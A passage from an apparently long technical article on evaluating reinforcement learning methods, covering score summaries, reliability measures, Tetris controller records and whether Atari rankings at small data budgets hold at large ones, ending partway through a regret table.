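TD-MPC2 has a better median than TD-MPC but a worse result in a bad run. PPO and SAC also swap order between those two rows, even though PPO had ten times as many steps. These gaps are only one or two points. The difference in the last row is clearer, with TD-MPC's spread about a third smaller than TD-MPC2's.

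A small spread is good only if the scores are good, since a method that fails every time is also consistent. The spread row therefore leaves out 27 tasks on which at least one method failed even in its 95th-percentile run. The percentiles also need many runs, which the paper acknowledges is a problem when each run is expensive, as with large language models. In a small navigation task that Patterson and colleagues studied, about 5% of DQN's runs did very badly. A researcher who made ten runs would see none of those failures 60% of the time, and no chart of those ten runs could then reveal them.

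### Profiles and averages across tasks

Highlighted curves work well for one task, but 59 tasks need 59 charts. In their 2021 paper, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a *performance profile*, which puts every run on every task into one curve. With $M$ tasks, $N$ runs on each and normalised scores $x_{m,n}$, the height of the curve at a score $\tau$ is the share of runs that did better than $\tau$:

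$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

Suppose eight runs on various games have human-normalised scores of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.3, 1.4 and 13.8. Three of them beat the human reference, so the profile's height at a score of 1 is 0.375. Poor runs affect the left of the curve and outstanding ones the right, so both groups remain visible, whereas an average would combine them.

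If one method's profile is higher everywhere, it is ahead at every level of score. Usually the profiles cross. After 200 million frames of Atari, IQN, another successor of DQN, seemed to be ahead of Rainbow at normalised scores of 2 and above but behind it at lower scores. A reader who wants a winner still has to decide which part of the curve matters, and each summary number makes that decision differently:

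| Summary of the eight scores | Value | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.29 | The 13.8, which supplies three quarters of the total |
| Median | 0.65 | The middle two scores |
| Interquartile mean | 0.75 | The middle four scores |
| Optimality gap | 0.40 | The average shortfall from 1, with no credit for going higher |

Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean to the median because it uses more of the data and so varies less from one experiment to the next. They ran five methods 100 times each on Atari 100k and drew smaller samples from the results. Estimating a median precisely took 50 to 100 runs. The expected median also depends on the number of runs. For the method SPR, it differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, which is more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival.

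They also recommend reporting an interval with the summary. The *stratified bootstrap* draws $N$ runs at random from each game's results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the summary. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. On Atari 100k this worked well with as few as ten runs per game, but not with three.

That figure is much lower than the 100 runs in the 2024 study by Jordan and colleagues. The studies used different tasks, and Jordan and colleagues averaged all the runs, including the worst, because they wanted to reward algorithms that work reliably on every problem. Extreme scores make an average harder to estimate, and the interquartile mean needs fewer runs partly because it excludes them.

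The interquartile mean can hide serious failures because it leaves out the lowest-scoring quarter of runs. Patterson and colleagues found that a few DQN agents in a cliff-walking task learned to jump off the cliff immediately in every episode. If a fifth of the runs on one task fail like this, the interquartile mean discards them all. Patterson and colleagues think the measure is most useful across a collection of games, where it stops very easy and nearly impossible games from dominating the result.

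Another of the recommended measures, the *probability of improvement*, is the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on a randomly chosen task. Agarwal and colleagues calculated it for published claims of improvement on Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. Several had a probability of only 50% to 70%, and one was no better than chance. The measure ignores the size of the win, so a method that is always 1% better gets the same value as one that is always twice as good.

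### Drops and worst cases

Profiles and interquartile means usually start from one score per run, so they leave out what happened during the run. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, provide measures for this. The *drawdown* is how far the current score $R_t$ has fallen below the best so far:

$$D_t = R_t - \max_{s \le t} R_s$$

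In the two-agent example at the start, agent B finished with a drawdown of −35 and agent A with one of −2.

They measure risk with *conditional value at risk*, a metric from finance that averages the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. With 20 runs and $\alpha$ at 10%, it is the average of the two lowest final scores. They apply the same formula to drawdowns, to changes from one test to the next, and to repeated trials of a finished controller. They measure ordinary variation by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

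"Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" tested five methods on simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs per task. SAC and TD3 had the best median scores, which were similar, but SAC was more reliable than TD3 during training on every measure. Both did relatively poorly on how consistently their controllers behaved after training. On Atari, Rainbow had a higher median score than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. The Atari comparison had only five runs per game, which is very few for judging worst cases.

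An engineer who plans to save the best checkpoint still has to test an unstable method more often to catch its peak. For an agent that lands helicopters, Patterson and colleagues suggest reporting the worst performance after the learning phase, because an agent with a good average can still crash sometimes.

### Why people still need a number

The strongest reply to critics of single-number summaries is that people have to choose between methods. An engineer with one robot will install one controller, and a funder needs comparable figures to judge whether a field is progressing. Even researchers who dislike rankings need a number when they tune a method, because the tuning program must have something to maximise. Patterson and colleagues accept this but warn that any single number loses details of the learning curve. Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks to check that an idea still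 works outside a carefully controlled experiment.

Some applied researchers combine many measures into one score. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of epidemic control, merges Chan and colleagues' reliability scores with measures designed for its own subject and ranks the methods by the total. The same method came first with and without the reliability scores, which makes choosing it easier to justify. But when the measures disagree, the winner depends on how much weight each one gets, and two health officials could reasonably choose different weights. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) instead defines separate measures for stability during training, consistency between runs and the finished controller's worst cases. A defender who can train only once can then give more weight to consistency.

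A single figure is also informative to a funder only if the benchmark tasks represent something the funder cares about. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), a paper about the simulated one-legged robot Hopper, argues that researchers still haven't properly established what their benchmarks represent.

Much of the conflict disappears if researchers publish the individual runs, because a reader can calculate any of these summaries from the runs but can't recover the runs from a summary. The Cleanba paper, which describes a system for training on many processors, aimed to show that its version of an older method, IMPALA, was faster in hours as well as efficient in steps. Teams that had reproduced IMPALA's results had shared only smoothed curves of score against steps, so Cleanba had to rerun the experiments.

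Those runs are now in Open RL Benchmark, a public collection of about 25,000 runs totalling more than eight years of training. It records both steps and elapsed time, so a reader can plot a run against either. Comparisons still need care, because the software libraries that supplied the runs test their agents in different ways and sometimes use different names for the same measurement.

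## What record scores in Tetris left out

Tetris researchers have mostly had only high scores to compare, without the full set of runs needed to check whether those scores were typical. They have used the game as a test problem since the mid-1990s, and the best published average has since risen from about 30 lines to 51 million. It is much harder to tell how much the learning methods improved.

### Controllers made of a few weights

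In Tetris, pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time onto a grid, normally 10 columns wide and 20 rows high. The player chooses how to rotate each piece and where it lands. A full row disappears, and the game ends when the pile leaves no room for the next piece. Most researchers ignore the time pressure, show the program only the current piece and give one point per cleared line. The task is to find a controller that clears as many lines as possible on average. Every game ends eventually, because some sequences of pieces end the game however well the player places them.

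Almost all the strong controllers choose a move in the same way. They try every placement of the current piece, describe each resulting board $s$ by a few measurements called *features*, and pick the board with the highest weighted sum:

$$V(s) = \sum_i w_i f_i(s)$$

One feature is the number of holes, meaning empty cells with a filled cell somewhere above them. Once somebody has chosen the features, a controller is just a list of weights, and learning to play means finding good weights.

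Algorta and Şimşek (2019), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, compiled a table of results that lists only the highest score from each publication. These are some of its entries:

| Year | Source of the weights | Rows | Lines cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Approximate value iteration | 16 | 30 |
| 1996 | λ-policy iteration | 19 | 2,800 |
| 2003 | Set by hand | 20 | 660,000 |
| 2005 | Evolutionary search, next piece known | 20 | 480,000,000 |
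| 2006 | Cross-entropy method | 20 | 348,895 |
| 2009 | Cross-entropy method, different features | 20 | 35,000,000 |
| 2013 | Classification-based policy iteration | 20 | 51,000,000 |

Pierre Dellacherie, a self-described average Tetris player, picked the 2003 controller's six features and adjusted their weights by trial and error, so the controller itself did no learning. It remained the best program of its kind until 2008. The 2005 controller has the highest score in the table, but that score isn't the accepted record because the controller could see the next piece as well as the current one. Researchers keep such scores separate because seeing the next piece lets a program plan two placements together.

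### Different rules and very long odds

Dellacherie's controller shows how much the rules matter, because other people could run it. Thiery and Scherrer (2009), in *Building Controllers for Tetris*, tested the same weights under several versions of the game and compared the results with the original score:

| Version of the game | Average lines |
|---|---|
| Original rules, where each piece needs room to enter the grid | 660,000 ± 27% |
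| Pieces enter from above the grid, and the controller avoids losing placements when it can | 5,200,000 ± 20% |
| The same, with 19 usable rows | 2,500,000 ± 20% |
| Pieces enter from above 20 rows, but the controller may choose a losing placement | 850,000 ± 20% |

Most researchers use the easier entry rule, so the fair comparison for their scores is the hand-made controller's score under that rule, about 5 million. The 2006 learning program scored well below that figure, and the 2009 program scored about seven times that figure.

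The order of the pieces matters even more. *Bitboard version of Tetris AI* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared three controllers on a board with only 10 rows. When the game dealt the seven shapes in shuffled sets instead of drawing each piece independently, average scores rose 35- to 58-fold, and the best of the three controllers became the worst.

Even under identical rules, scores vary enormously from game to game. A good controller keeps bringing the pile back down, so its chance of meeting a fatal sequence hardly changes as the game goes on. Thiery and Scherrer explain that the scores should then follow a geometric distribution, which for long games is almost the same as an exponential one:

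$$P(\text{score} > x) \approx e^{-x/\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is both the controller's true average and the standard deviation. A controller that averages 20 million lines will clear fewer than 2.1 million in one game in ten and more than 60 million in one game in twenty. The tests by Chen and colleagues fit this pattern closely. Two controllers each played 10,000 games on the small board and averaged 5,152 and 4,189 lines, with standard deviations of 5,138 and 4,153.

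The average of $N$ games therefore has a typical error of $\mu/\sqrt{N}$, and the usual 95% interval is

$$\pm \frac{2}{\sqrt{N}} \text{ of the average}$$

If a controller averages 20 million lines over 20 games, the margin of error is ±45%, so its true average could be anywhere from 11 to 29 million. An exact calculation that allows for the lopsided shape of the exponential distribution gives 13.5 to 33 million. Narrowing the interval to ±2% takes 10,000 games.

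The 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition avoided this problem by counting the points a program collected in a fixed number of moves. A program that lost a game continued on an empty board. Thiery and Scherrer, whose program won the Tetris event, report that this measure varied much less. Under the standard scoring, though, it would barely distinguish the strongest controllers. Each piece has four cells and each line has ten, so any program that survives clears about four lines for every ten pieces, whether its games would have lasted a million lines or fifty million.

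### Two ways to search for weights

The *cross-entropy method*, which produced the 2006 and 2009 entries, treats a controller as a point in space and looks for the region where good ones lie. Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer (2013), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris*, used it in this form:

1. Start with a bell curve for each weight, centred on 0 with a variance of 100.
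2. Draw a set of controllers at random from those curves. On the large board they drew 100.
3. Let each controller play, and record its score. On the large board each one played a single game.
4. Keep the best tenth.
5. Move each curve's centre to the average weight among the survivors, and set its variance to their variance plus a constant, here 4. Then return to step 2.

If $m$ controllers survive and $\theta_i(j)$ is the $j$-th weight of survivor $i$, step 5 is

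$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\theta_i(j), \qquad \sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\theta_i(j)-\mu_j\right)^2 + 4$$

The added constant stops the search from narrowing too soon. A weak controller can reach the best tenth through a lucky game, but averaging all the controllers in that tenth reduces its influence. Step 3 takes the most computing time, because better controllers play longer games.

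*Classification-based modified policy iteration*, or CBMPI, was the new method in the 2013 paper. It judges individual placements instead of whole games:

1. Take $N$ positions, each a board and a falling piece, from a prepared collection.
2. In each position, try every placement $a$ (the paper allows for 32), and then let the current controller place $m$ more pieces.
3. Score each placement by the lines cleared along the way plus an estimate $v$ of what the final position is worth:

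$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{m} r_t + v(s_{m+1})$$

4. Use these short games to improve the estimate $v$ for the next round.
5. Look for the weights whose choices lose least, on average, compared with the best placement found in each position:

$$\text{loss}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\max_a \hat{Q}(s_i,a) - \hat{Q}(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right]$$

If the best placement in a position is worth 12 lines and a controller $\pi$ would choose one worth 10, that position adds 2 to the sum. Step 5 uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that resembles the cross-entropy method, but it looks up each candidate's choices in the stored table of $\hat{Q}$ values instead of having the candidate play. One round therefore uses $32N(m+1)$ samples (simulated moves), however good the controller has become. On the small board, 8 million samples with $m=2$ were enough for about 83,000 positions per round.

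### A tie on average and a record at the top

Gabillon and colleagues ran each method 100 times on the large board and tested each controller on 20 games. The cross-entropy method averaged 20 million lines after 1.7 billion samples. CBMPI averaged 21 million lines after a reported 256 million samples, fewer by a factor of 6.6. The paper also gives a budget of 16 million samples per round, which would total only 128 million over the eight rounds. The text of the longer journal version, *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration and its Application to the Game of Tetris* (Scherrer, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015), gives 32 million per round, which matches the 256 million total.

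The two methods' scores are statistically tied. They differ by 5%, but each is an average over 2,000 games, and luck within games alone makes that average uncertain by at least 4.5%. The journal version rounds both scores to 20 million.

The record came from a different calculation. Gabillon and colleagues picked the best controllers from all their experiments and tested them again over 10,000 games each. They compared two winners with the best earlier controllers, called DU and BDU:

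| Controller | Small board | Large board |
|---|---|---|
| DU | 3,800 | 31 million |
| BDU, the best from the cross-entropy method | 4,200 | 36 million |
| DT-10, from CBMPI on the small board | 5,000 | 29 million |
| DT-20, from CBMPI on the large board | 4,300 | 51 million |

The figure of 51 million comes from 10,000 new games and should be accurate to about 2%, so DT-20 is an exceptional controller for those rules. But it clears 2.4 times as many lines as the average controller from the same method. CBMPI's record is 42% higher than the cross-entropy method's, although the two methods' averages are about the same.

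Scherrer and colleagues suggest that CBMPI produced the record because its results varied more between runs. The earlier formula for the best of several draws gives a rough estimate of the variation needed. If CBMPI's controllers had true averages spread around 21 million with a standard deviation of 12 million, the best of 100 would reach 51 million. For the cross-entropy method, a standard deviation of 6.4 million would produce BDU's 36 million. The actual numbers of candidates may not have been 100, since BDU came from an earlier project and DT-20 from several experiments. Still, a wider spread is enough to explain the record, even if CBMPI had no advantage in a typical run.

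When Chen and colleagues ran the two CBMPI controllers on their own simulator, the small-board scores closely matched the published ones. On the large board, they played only ten games with each controller, and DT-10 averaged 54 million and DT-20 75 million. Ten games give an interval of ±63%, so these are not new records, but they are surprisingly high. If DT-10's true average is 29 million, ten games would average 54 million or more only about 1% of the time, so the simulators may differ in some detail that matters more in long games.

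### How much the features contributed

The clearest evidence about features comes from Boumaza (2013), in *How to design good Tetris players*, who used CMA-ES directly on the weights. The comparison covers three sources of weights and two sets of features, all on the large board:

| Source of the weights | Dellacherie's six features | Six plus two more |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 6.6 million | – |
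| Cross-entropy method | 17 million | 35 million |
| CMA-ES | 16.6 million | 36.3 million |

Each figure is uncertain by about 20%. Weights found by automatic search scored about 2.5 times as high as the hand-set weights, and the two search methods tied twice. Adding two features, the depth of material above holes and the number of rows containing holes, doubled both methods' scores. Boumaza got the 36.3 million by averaging the weights from 20 runs into one controller and testing that, rather than by picking the best run. Other people can repeat this more easily than a lucky run.

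A change of features also explains much of the jump between 2006 and 2009. The 2006 program relied mainly on the height of each column and the differences between neighbouring columns. (Algorta and Şimşek list it in their table as using Dellacherie's features, but Thiery and Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues, and Boumaza all describe the older set.) The 2009 program used the same general method with Dellacherie's features and the two new ones, and scored a hundred times higher.

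Gabillon and colleagues compared two feature sets in the same experiments on the small board. With nine Dellacherie-style features, CBMPI averaged 4,300 lines after 80 million samples, and the cross-entropy method averaged 3,000 after 65 million. With the column-height features, both reached about 500 lines after 150 million samples. CBMPI led at a similar sample budget only with the better features, and changing the features made a bigger difference than changing the method.

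The method still matters. λ-policy iteration tries to predict how many lines each position will yield and chooses moves by that prediction. It averaged only 400 lines, even with the better features. Gabillon and colleagues concluded that a weighted sum can rank placements well even when it predicts the final score poorly.

A neural network can also get much more out of weak features than a weighted sum can. In *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) trained a network with 250 hidden units on features close to the column-height set. It averaged 4,900 lines on the small board over five runs, and 5,300 in the best run. However, it used far more experience than CBMPI, training for 400,000 games. At 4,900 lines per game, the last 10,000 games alone took about 120 million moves, more than CBMPI's whole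 small-board budget. Elfwing et al. considered the standard board infeasible because learning would take too long, so their method has no entry in the large-board records.

### What the sample count left out

CBMPI's count of 256 million samples excludes the games that produced its training positions. Those games were played by DU, which averages 31 million lines on the large board and is a better player than the average controller that CBMPI trained on those positions.

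CBMPI learned in positions that DU, a strong player, reaches, though it didn't copy DU's moves. If DU took as many samples to train as one cross-entropy run, the first CBMPI controller would need a total of nearly 2 billion, more than the method it was supposed to beat. Two CBMPI runs that shared the same positions would average about 1.1 billion, so the saving returns by the second run for anyone who repeats the experiment. A new game that has no strong player yet has no such positions to reuse.

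It is unclear how much CBMPI needs an expert's positions. A good player keeps the pile low, but Gabillon and colleagues got much better results after they selected positions with a wider range of heights, which suggests that variety may matter more than expertise. Algorta and Şimşek note that the best way to select positions is not well understood.

Testing used even more uncounted experience. At 2.5 pieces per line, one average game by DT-20 lasts about 128 million moves, half the training budget. Testing a typical CBMPI controller on 20 games takes about a billion moves, and the final retest of DT-20 took more than a trillion. Boumaza needed 15 hours to test one controller on ten games. At that speed, 10,000 games would take one processor about 1.7 years.

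CBMPI doesn't seem to have saved time, either. Algorta and Şimşek write that it takes at least as long as the earlier cross-entropy program to reach a good level. They don't give timings, but the claim is plausible because simulated Tetris moves take little computing time. Thiery and Scherrer's controllers made tens of thousands of moves per second on a desktop computer in 2009. At 20,000 per second, the cross-entropy program's 1.7 billion samples would take about 24 hours and CBMPI's 256 million less than four. CBMPI's search through its stored table could take up the 20-hour difference.

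### Learning Tetris faster

Training on the standard Tetris board took months. Boumaza cut this to hours by raising the chance of each of the awkward S and Z pieces from 1 in 7 to 3 in 11, which made controllers lose sooner. These controllers still averaged 36.3 million lines in ordinary games. Controllers trained on a smaller board, the more obvious shortcut, averaged only 17 million.

Other researchers have tried to train Tetris controllers without an expert's help. Least-squares policy iteration, an older method, needed an initial controller that could already score points to start learning. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) introduced a method that could learn without one, and reported learning curves averaged over five seeds rather than trying for a record score.

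*Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2019) introduced M-learning, which improves a controller using the positions it meets in its own game. M-learning relied on a simpler kind of prior knowledge, the sign of each weight. Most players know that holes are bad, for example, even if they couldn't say how bad. Later that year, *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2019) found that M-learning was considerably slower without the signs, so it introduced a version that learns them first. In each position, this version tries the placements in short simulated games and notes whether the best one has more or less of each feature than the alternatives. It fixes a feature's sign when a statistical test finds a clear pattern. It then gives all the features equal weight and gradually allows the weights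 to differ.

The new method ran 100 times on the small board, using at most 3,400 simulated moves per round, while CBMPI used 170,000. After 400 rounds, it was far ahead of every method that didn't know the signs in advance. By then it had used at most 1.4 million moves, and CBMPI had used about 68 million. This is strong evidence that the new method learns faster, but the set-up was difficult for CBMPI because its moves were spread over hundreds of small rounds. In the 2013 experiment, it had a similar total of 80 million samples in ten large rounds.

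The most recent work is by Chen and colleagues, who built a fast simulator and compared two ways of training with PPO on the small board in March 2026. One updated the controller after each complete game, and the other after every 2,048 moves:

| | Update after each game | Update every 2,048 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in training | 69 million | 61,440 |
| Time for one run | 3 hours | under 3 minutes |
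| Average score late in training | 3,840 | 3,829 |
| Retest over 10,000 games | 4,965 | 3,591 |
| Large board, without further training | 32.1 million | 13.9 million |

Chen and colleagues describe the final training performance as nearly identical, with a thousandth of the experience. But the 3,840 comes from games the agent played while learning, when it still made some random choices, and the 3,829 comes from separate tests. In the retest, the controller with more training was 38% better, and on the large board it cleared more than twice as many lines. The quick version is still remarkable for three minutes on an ordinary computer, and someone who wants to try out ideas may prefer it. Its lead in sample efficiency over older methods is less certain, because the paper's comparison table gives CBMPI's samples for one round, the cross-entropy method's for ten rounds, and a number of games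 rather than samples for the neural network of Elfwing and colleagues.

### An experiment that could decide between the methods

Nobody has yet shown whether CBMPI is a better way to find Tetris controllers or mainly a more variable one that started with better training positions. To find out, researchers could run CBMPI and the cross-entropy method at least 100 times each, on the same simulator and with the same features. Half of the CBMPI runs would take positions from DU's games, and their reported hours and moves would include DU's training. The other half would take positions from their own games. For every run, the researchers would publish the final controller's score on a retest, the hours taken, and the moves used in training and in testing.

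Those figures would show what each method achieves with a given number of samples or hours. If samples are the limit and DU's positions aren't counted, one cross-entropy run uses about as many samples as six CBMPI runs. With the standard deviation of 12 million estimated earlier, the best of the six would average about 36 million lines, against 20 million for the single cross-entropy run, so CBMPI's variability would be an advantage. But finding the best of the six with 20 test games each would take about 6 billion moves, several times as many as training them. Testing on Boumaza's harder games could take fewer moves, provided that they rank controllers in the same order as ordinary games. If hours are the limit, and Algorta and Şimşek are right about CBMPI's speed, the choice is between one cross-entropy run, with an expected score of 20 million lines, and one CBMPI run, with an expected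 score of 21 million.

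## Whether rankings at a small data budget hold at a large one

The choice between the two Tetris methods depends on how many samples or hours a researcher can use. Few researchers can run every method they want to compare at the largest budget, so they run short experiments and hope that the method ahead at the end would stay ahead in a longer one. Others have little data and pick the method with the best score after weeks of play, assuming it will also do best on a small budget. Atari researchers have done both, and their published scores are detailed enough to check how well each assumption holds.

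### Sixty games at four budgets

Machado and colleagues trained DQN and the linear method on 60 Atari games and recorded their scores after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. They averaged 24 runs per game for the linear method but only five for DQN, which needs graphics processors. By their account, DQN was better in fewer than 20% of the games at 10 million frames, and the two were comparable at 100 million. In the game Beam Rider the lead changed hands early:

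| Frames | Linear method | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,149 | 694 |
| 50 million | 1,851 | 4,552 |
| 100 million | 2,116 | 4,977 |
| 200 million | 2,232 | 5,701 |

Machado and colleagues say DQN needs so much experience partly because, unlike the linear method, it has to learn its own features from the screen.

Beam Rider is only one game, but the full results allow a count. Going by the average scores alone, DQN led in 12 of the 60 games at 10 million frames and in 27 at 50 million. At 200 million frames, 59 games have a score for both methods, and DQN led in 30 of them. The next table shows what became of the early leads in those 59 games:

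| Leader at 10 million frames | Games | Still ahead at 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Linear method | 48 | 28 |
| DQN | 11 | 10 |

The early leader therefore finished ahead in 38 of 59 games, or 64%, compared with about half expected by chance. DQN, the slow starter, almost always kept an early lead, but the linear method lost 20 of its 48. The leader at 50 million frames, a quarter of the full budget, finished ahead in 49 games, or 83%. Most of the learning was over by 100 million frames. After that, the linear method improved significantly in 22 of the 60 games and DQN in 18.

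Whether the ranking holds also depends on the choice of games. On the 26 games later used in Atari 100k, DQN led in only four at 10 million frames but in 15 at 200 million, so the overall winner changed. On all 59 games, DQN caught up by 200 million frames but did not take the lead.

Some of the 21 changes of leader have little to do with how fast each method learns. In Carnival, Centipede and Wizard of Wor, the linear method's score fell significantly between 100 and 200 million frames. In Centipede it dropped from 15,600 to 1,189, which put DQN ahead with 2,839. Other changes may be due to chance. In Seaquest, the two methods' final scores were 1,403 and 1,486, but DQN's runs had a standard deviation of 741.

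The earliest of these scores was taken at ten million frames, 25 times the experience allowed in Atari 100k, so the count can't show how well a ranking at 100,000 steps would hold up.

### How Rainbow became a weak opponent

A method can also start slowly because its settings suit a longer run. Machado and colleagues used nearly all of DQN's original settings, which its developers had chosen for runs much longer than 10 million frames. In *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, Kielak (2020) tested how much this can matter at 10 million frames. A DQN variant called Episodic Backward Update had beaten standard DQN in 20 of 25 games. When Kielak shortened DQN's initial exploration and let it update after every step instead of every fourth, the variant beat it in only 14.

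The same problem caused a dispute over Atari 100k. When Kaiser and colleagues introduced SimPLe in March 2019, they compared it with Rainbow, the leading method for long runs. They tuned Rainbow by trying several combinations of settings on the game Pong, training five agents with each for 1 million steps. But for three important settings, they settled on the same values Rainbow's developers had used for 50 million steps. The agent waited 20,000 steps before it began to learn, made one update every four steps, and counted three steps of actual reward in each update before relying on its own prediction of the rest.

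With the first of those settings, learning doesn't start until a fifth of the way through a 100,000-step run. Tuning on Pong was unlikely to reveal this problem. The tuned Rainbow scored −19.5 there after 100,000 steps, close to random play, and 19.9 after 500,000. A search that ran to 1 million steps could favour settings that worked well only after the first 100,000.

Two groups of settings designed for short runs followed:

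| | Rainbow in the SimPLe paper | van Hasselt and colleagues | Kielak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| Updates per step after that | 1/4 | 1 | 8 |
| Updates in 100,000 steps | 20,000 | about 100,000 | 640,000 |
| Games won against SimPLe, out of 26 | 6 | 17, later 13 | 13 |

The first reply, *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019), began with a theoretical argument. If a learned model of a game perfectly matches everything the agent has seen, and practice in the model always starts from a position the agent has visited, then one step of practice gives the agent exactly what replaying its stored experience would. An imperfect model should do no better. Rainbow already stores its experience, so it ought to be able to match SimPLe by replaying more of it.

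Besides making the changes in the table, van Hasselt and colleagues counted 20 steps of actual reward in each update instead of three. Their version reached SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It replayed 3.2 million stored steps, about a fifth as many as SimPLe took in its predicted games. They compared it with the scores in SimPLe's first preprint. Kaiser and colleagues later improved those scores, and with the improved scores each method again led in 13 games.

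Kielak's version of Rainbow had a median more than ten percentage points higher than SimPLe's. It trained in less than 24 hours on eight processor cores, while the full version of SimPLe took more than three weeks. In Freeway, the game with SimPLe's largest reported gain in efficiency, the original Rainbow baseline scored 0.1, SimPLe 16.7, and Kielak's Rainbow 25.

SimPLe still had large leads in a few games, scoring 62,584 to 21,328 against Kielak's version of Rainbow in Crazy Climber and 12.8 to 1.3 in Pong. It also showed that an agent could learn many different Atari games by practising inside a learned model. But it no longer had a general advantage in sample efficiency over methods that learn without a model. Kielak credits the extra updates for the original gain, but the experiment doesn't fully support this, because Kielak's Rainbow also explored for a shorter time and refreshed its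 learning targets more often.

SimPLe's advantage over PPO also disappeared with more data. Kaiser and colleagues found that the two methods performed equally well at 500,000 steps. When they used PPO to continue training SimPLe's controller from 100,000 steps, it had a useful head start but ended up scoring lower than PPO alone. They suspect that the controller had nearly stopped exploring. Exploring little helps an agent score well at 100,000 steps, but leaves it little chance of improving afterwards.

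Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) suggest in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* that Rainbow's original settings may be over-tuned to 200 million frames, and the new ones to 100,000 steps. If so, a user with a different task or budget should expect to tune again.

### An old method with a new lead

Retuning Rainbow made it a stronger baseline, but researchers had chosen it because they assumed that the best method at 200 million frames would also be the best at 100,000 steps. In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) tested this assumption by training DQN and six of its successors on Atari 100k.

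One of them, the *dueling network* from 2016, estimates separately how good a situation is and how much better or worse each action would make it. C51, QR-DQN and IQN predict how future reward is distributed instead of just its average. C51 and IQN are stronger than the dueling network at 200 million frames. Double-Q corrects over-optimistic predictions, and prioritised replay revisits surprising experience more often. These are the human-normalised scores after 100,000 steps:

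| Method | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling network | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double-Q | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

The dueling network beats IQN in every column, so that reversal doesn't depend on the statistic. The comparison with C51 does depend on it, because the dueling network's median is about two and a half times C51's but its mean is slightly lower. Double-Q has the highest mean of all, but the differences in the means are too small to rank Double-Q, C51 and the dueling network. Double-Q leads the dueling network by 0.025, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.02.

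The bottom row is evidence for the assumption that Korkmaz criticises. Researchers developed all six successors for long runs, and all six also scored higher than DQN in short ones, although IQN's lead in the median is within the margin of error. Someone who used the ranking at 200 million frames to choose an algorithm for short runs would have correctly avoided DQN but picked the wrong successor.

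Korkmaz also gave every method the same 100,000-step settings, taken from DrQ, a 2021 method that trains a dueling network on slightly altered copies of each screen image. These settings may not be fair to all the methods, because they were chosen for an agent built on a dueling network. After the Rainbow dispute, it is hard to assume that the other six would perform their best with them.

In the table, Double-Q and prioritised replay have medians no better than C51's, even though they learn only averages. This gives some reason to doubt Korkmaz's explanation that C51 and IQN did poorly because of their greater capacity, since learning a whole distribution takes more data than learning an average. The dueling network is far ahead of all the other methods, whether they learn distributions or averages. Its design may be better suited to small budgets, or the settings may happen to suit it.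 Tuning each method separately would show which explanation is right.

Korkmaz's criticism of DrQ doesn't depend on that explanation. The DrQ paper reported an 82% improvement over van Hasselt and colleagues' version of Rainbow, but it didn't compare DrQ with the plain dueling network it was built on. In Korkmaz's comparison, the plain network scores 11% less than DrQ's published result and 15% more than a later reproduction of DrQ by Agarwal and colleagues. Gaps that small between separate papers could come from differences in code or testing. Still, much of the reported 82% may have come from the dueling network and its settings rather than from altering the images.

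Korkmaz also objects to the benchmark's choice of games. Kaiser and colleagues kept only those in which SimPLe or Rainbow had beaten random play within 100,000 steps. A new method that learned quickly in one of the excluded games would get no credit for it.

### What the theorem proves

Korkmaz offers a mathematical explanation as well. It concerns agents that estimate the value of an action as a weighted sum of $d$ features. A larger $d$ means a larger model, with more weights to learn. A second quantity, $I$, measures how badly those features fit the problem even with the best possible weights. Earlier work by Zanette and colleagues (2020) had shown that the best achievable regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is, apart from constants and logarithms,

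$$R(K) \approx H\left(d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,I\,K\right)$$

The first term is the reward lost while the agent learns the weights. It grows more and more slowly, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The second is the reward lost because the features are imperfect, and this loss continues in every episode, however long the agent trains. A small model has a small first term and a large second one, and a large, accurate model has the reverse.

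Take a large model with 100 features and a small one with about 32, and choose the errors as Korkmaz's proof does. With $H$ set to 1, the formula gives:

| Episodes | Small model's regret | Large model's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 32,600 |
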